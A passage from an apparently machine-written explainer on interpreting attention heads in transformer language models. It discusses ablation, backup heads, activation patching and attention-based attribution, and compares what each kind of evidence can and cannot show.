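The learned head helped the model choose between meanings of an ambiguous word. Switching it off lowered accuracy on one test of this from 83.4% to 81.6% with a six-layer decoder, and from 79.3% to 76.1% with a one-layer decoder. It also made translations of long sentences worse. These losses come from disabling a head the model had learned to use, so a model trained with eight fixed heads might not have them.

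*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also fixes the decoder's self-attention, with similar translation quality. It reports that cross-attention is much more important. GPT-like models have no cross-attention, and their self-attention also has to search the text by content, as induction heads do. Fixing all their attention patterns would probably hurt them much more.

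### Attention and behaviour in language models

Recent experiments have also found that language models can behave differently even when their attention weights are similar. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to use a particular word. When the pressure to say the word was high, the average attention weight on its mention in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. But these averages cover all the heads in each layer, so they could hide a difference in a few heads that matter.

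*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of text inserted into a model's context. Only one kind affected the model's behaviour, and a different kind got the most attention. The study is small, with 36 matched cases, and it measures attention in only one layer, again averaged over heads.

A recognisable attention pattern doesn't show which behaviour a head promotes. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports ablations on 180 small transformers that could apply either a hierarchical or a linear rule to unfamiliar inputs. Ablating heads that detect violations of the rule made models more linear, while ablating heads that match signs made them more hierarchical.

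Still, attention weights can help show which parts of the input affect a prediction if researchers first learn how to interpret them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a simple linear model to predict, from attention weights, how removing parts of the input would affect the output. This method performed about as well as one that runs new ablations for every example, which takes much more computation. But it doesn't capture interactions between tokens, such as two words that matter only together. The weights also relate to the whole distribution over possible next tokens, not to the particular token the model writes.

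### When other heads take over

Ablation can underestimate what a head normally does, because later heads may respond to its absence. GPT-2 small has such backups in the circuit that chooses between "John" and "Mary". Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct name, and backup head B adds 0.2 while A is working but 1.5 when A is missing (the numbers are invented):

| | From A | From B | Total |
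|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| A removed, B free to respond | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A removed, B held at its normal output | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Ablating A in the ordinary way gives an effect of 0.7, while ablating it with B held fixed gives 2.0. The 0.7 measures how much the model depends on A, and the 2.0 measures how much A contributes in a normal run. Someone reading a heatmap of the normal run could therefore be right that A is active, even if removing A hardly changes the answer.

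This happens in more than one circuit. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites a study of nine models in which ablation activated dormant backup components and distorted estimates of each component's importance.

The same paper cites a proof that patching can attribute to one component an effect that also depends on others. For example, suppose that signals from two heads each add 1 to a logit, and add another 2 if both are present, for a total of 4. Replacing either head's output with one that lacks the signal lowers the total to 1, so each head seems to have an effect of 3. These effects add up to 6, which is more than the total of 4. Patching one signal into a run with neither gives an effect of only 1.

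How an ablation's effect is measured can also change the conclusion. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns against relying only on whether the predicted token changes. If removing a head lowers the probability of the right token from 99% to 60%, the prediction and the accuracy score stay the same, but the logarithm of the probability falls from −0.01 to −0.51.

The paper also recommends choosing heads on one set of examples, testing them on another, and comparing them with other heads from the same layers. In its own test of 144 heads, the five selected heads had a larger effect than random heads or other heads from the same layers, but the evidence that they were specific to the task was not robust.

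### What each kind of evidence supports

These methods answer different questions about a head:

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observation of the weights | Where the head reads from on these texts | What it copies and whether that matters |
| Size of each contribution | Which tokens supply most of the head's output | Whether later layers use that output |
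| Ablation | Whether the model needs the head for this task | What the head normally contributes, if others can replace it |
| Patching | Whether changing a particular signal changes the answer | Whether the signal matters in other contexts or depends on other heads |

Patching can support the most specific claims, as when moving the queries of filter heads made a Llama model choose a different list item. Combining patching with ablation is better than using either alone. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses patching to find three types of heads that can change a model's answers on a rule-finding task, then removes the highest-scoring heads of each type. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. To get the same result by starting with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, the researchers had to remove almost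 all the heads in the model. This is good evidence that the model needs the selected heads, although randomly chosen heads would have been a stricter comparison than the heads least likely to matter.
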